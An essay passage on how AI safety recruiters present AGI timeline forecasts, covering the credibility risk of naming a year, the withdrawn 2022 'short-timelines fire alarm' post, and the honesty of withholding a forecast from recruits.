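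### Choosing what to lead with

Nobody has tested the four appeals against each other on people considering careers in AI safety, so any ranking is partly guesswork. Present harm and interesting work are probably the best openings for most technical people, because neither requires them to accept a disputed forecast. A recruiter can then explain why the same problems might become much more serious. Future generations are a good opening for someone who has already shown an interest in them, and "in your lifetime" suits someone who asks why the work can't wait.

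In 2026, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, used the title "AGI poses extreme risks" for its AI careers page on social media. The title gives no date for the danger, so it may keep readers who think AGI is far off, though probably not those who find the whole idea absurd.

An organisation that tests these openings should measure how many recruits stay in the field, as well as how many people apply. For example, an invitation that brings 40 applicants, of whom eight are still in the field three years later, produces more lasting recruits than one that brings 100 applicants, of whom five are. An appeal also affects which views people in the field hold, through the selection effect. If recruiters only attract people who expect AGI by 2032, few people in the field will argue for the slower projects that Ord thinks it undervalues.

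### What a missed date costs

A recruiter who names a year also risks damaging the field's reputation. Ord points out that most people hear a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will hear it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

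Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote that scenario. In his forecast, as Ord describes it, the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Even if his probabilities were exactly right, someone who recruited people by telling them this AI would arrive by 2028 would have a 73% chance of being wrong.

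*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people should pause and reconsider the field's focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared. A commenter objected that 2028 was the wrong test, because most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The post's author hadn't known this, and said that almost all the worry they heard was about the next few years. So even an interested reader may remember only the earliest dates and judge everyone by them.

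Cotton-Barratt saw this problem in 2015. He thought it was hard to ask someone to spend 20 years preparing for a possibility when the work would very likely look like a waste of time afterwards, even if it had been worth doing. He also worried that if work on early dates became too prominent and seemed too confident, and those dates proved wrong, it would be harder to get attention for the later dates he thought more likely at the time.

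Recruiters can't protect their credibility just by choosing a later year for AGI, because a date that is too late can also damage a forecaster's credibility. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky criticises Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, for relying as late as 2020 on an estimate that AGI was about 30 years away. He believes this view controlled funding and crowded out better ones. One respondent thought that Ajeya Cotra, who had made the 30-year estimate, would deserve some credit if the more aggressive forecasts turned out to be much too early.

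Brundage thought the subject of AGI timelines was overrated. He argued that surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that slightly better ones wouldn't persuade the remaining doubters. He also thought that knowing what was coming helped less than one might expect. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had been confident that language and image models would improve greatly between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't prepare them much, because they still had to study each system's risks when it appeared. Most of the necessary work, such as assessing risks and getting competent people into government, was the same for any reasonable range of dates. He also mentioned the danger of seeming to speculate, but called this his weakest reason. Elmore similarly argues that a plan that depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be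 worth pursuing.

They are right about the opening conversation, since a policymaker doesn't need a date to see that AI companies should test their models. They are less convincing about career advice. In tlevin's example, choosing between a degree and a job depended on how much weight to give the years before 2029. A recruiter can leave dates out of a poster, but a student who responds to it will need them before committing to a five-year doctorate.

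### The alarm that its author withdrew

In April 2022, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* argued against further caution about dates and called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to switch to warning the public. Based on a week of new results, including Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, it estimated a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous systems within three to seven years (2025 to 2029). Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) brought the call to readers of a popular economics blog.

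The author claimed that nobody would lose credibility if the danger hadn't arrived in three years, because AI's effects on society would be obvious by then. A critic replied that "Crying wolf is always a thing," that lots of inventions affect society, and that the author had named no event that would show the prediction to be wrong. Another reader pointed out that the post contained no plan and feared that the movement would use up its influence and achieve nothing.

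On 10 April the author apologised for a rash post and withdrew the call for an alarm, but not the forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. About three years after the post, one commenter wrote that it had been right and its critics wrong, and that people who had bet against it had lost. The same commenter thought the movement would plausibly have been in a better place if it had begun talking openly about short timelines in 2022. (Another reader noted that AI had passed the bet's benchmark and mathematics tests but not yet its two real-world ones.)

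These later comments show that staying silent can also do harm, but they don't show that the alarm would have worked. The critics' best objection was that there was no plan, and ChatGPT's release didn't weaken that objection. A recruiter can avoid that mistake by telling people about a danger only when they can do something about it, such as take a course that starts next month or apply for a job that is open now.

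The episode also bears on whether recruiters should tell people when they expect AGI. Suppose a recruiter privately expects AGI in 2030 and persuades a student to begin a five-year doctorate by talking only about interesting research. The student may turn down a job that she could have started at once and would have preferred had she known what the recruiter believed. The recruiter has told her nothing false, but has still misled her about something that matters to her decision. A recruiter who expects AGI in 2070 and lets a student think it is five years away wrongs her in the same way, particularly if she leaves university or stops saving for retirement.

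Recruiters can lead with another subject as long as recruits hear the forecast before they make a choice that is hard to reverse. The forecast should be given as a range, with a definition of the predicted event and some account of who disagrees. Ord's version would be a 10% chance within about 3 years, an even chance by 2038 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. A recruiter might lose a few people by admitting that much uncertainty. But the experiments have found little sign that an earlier date makes people do more, so exaggerating how soon AGI will come would probably gain too few recruits to make up for the lost trust.
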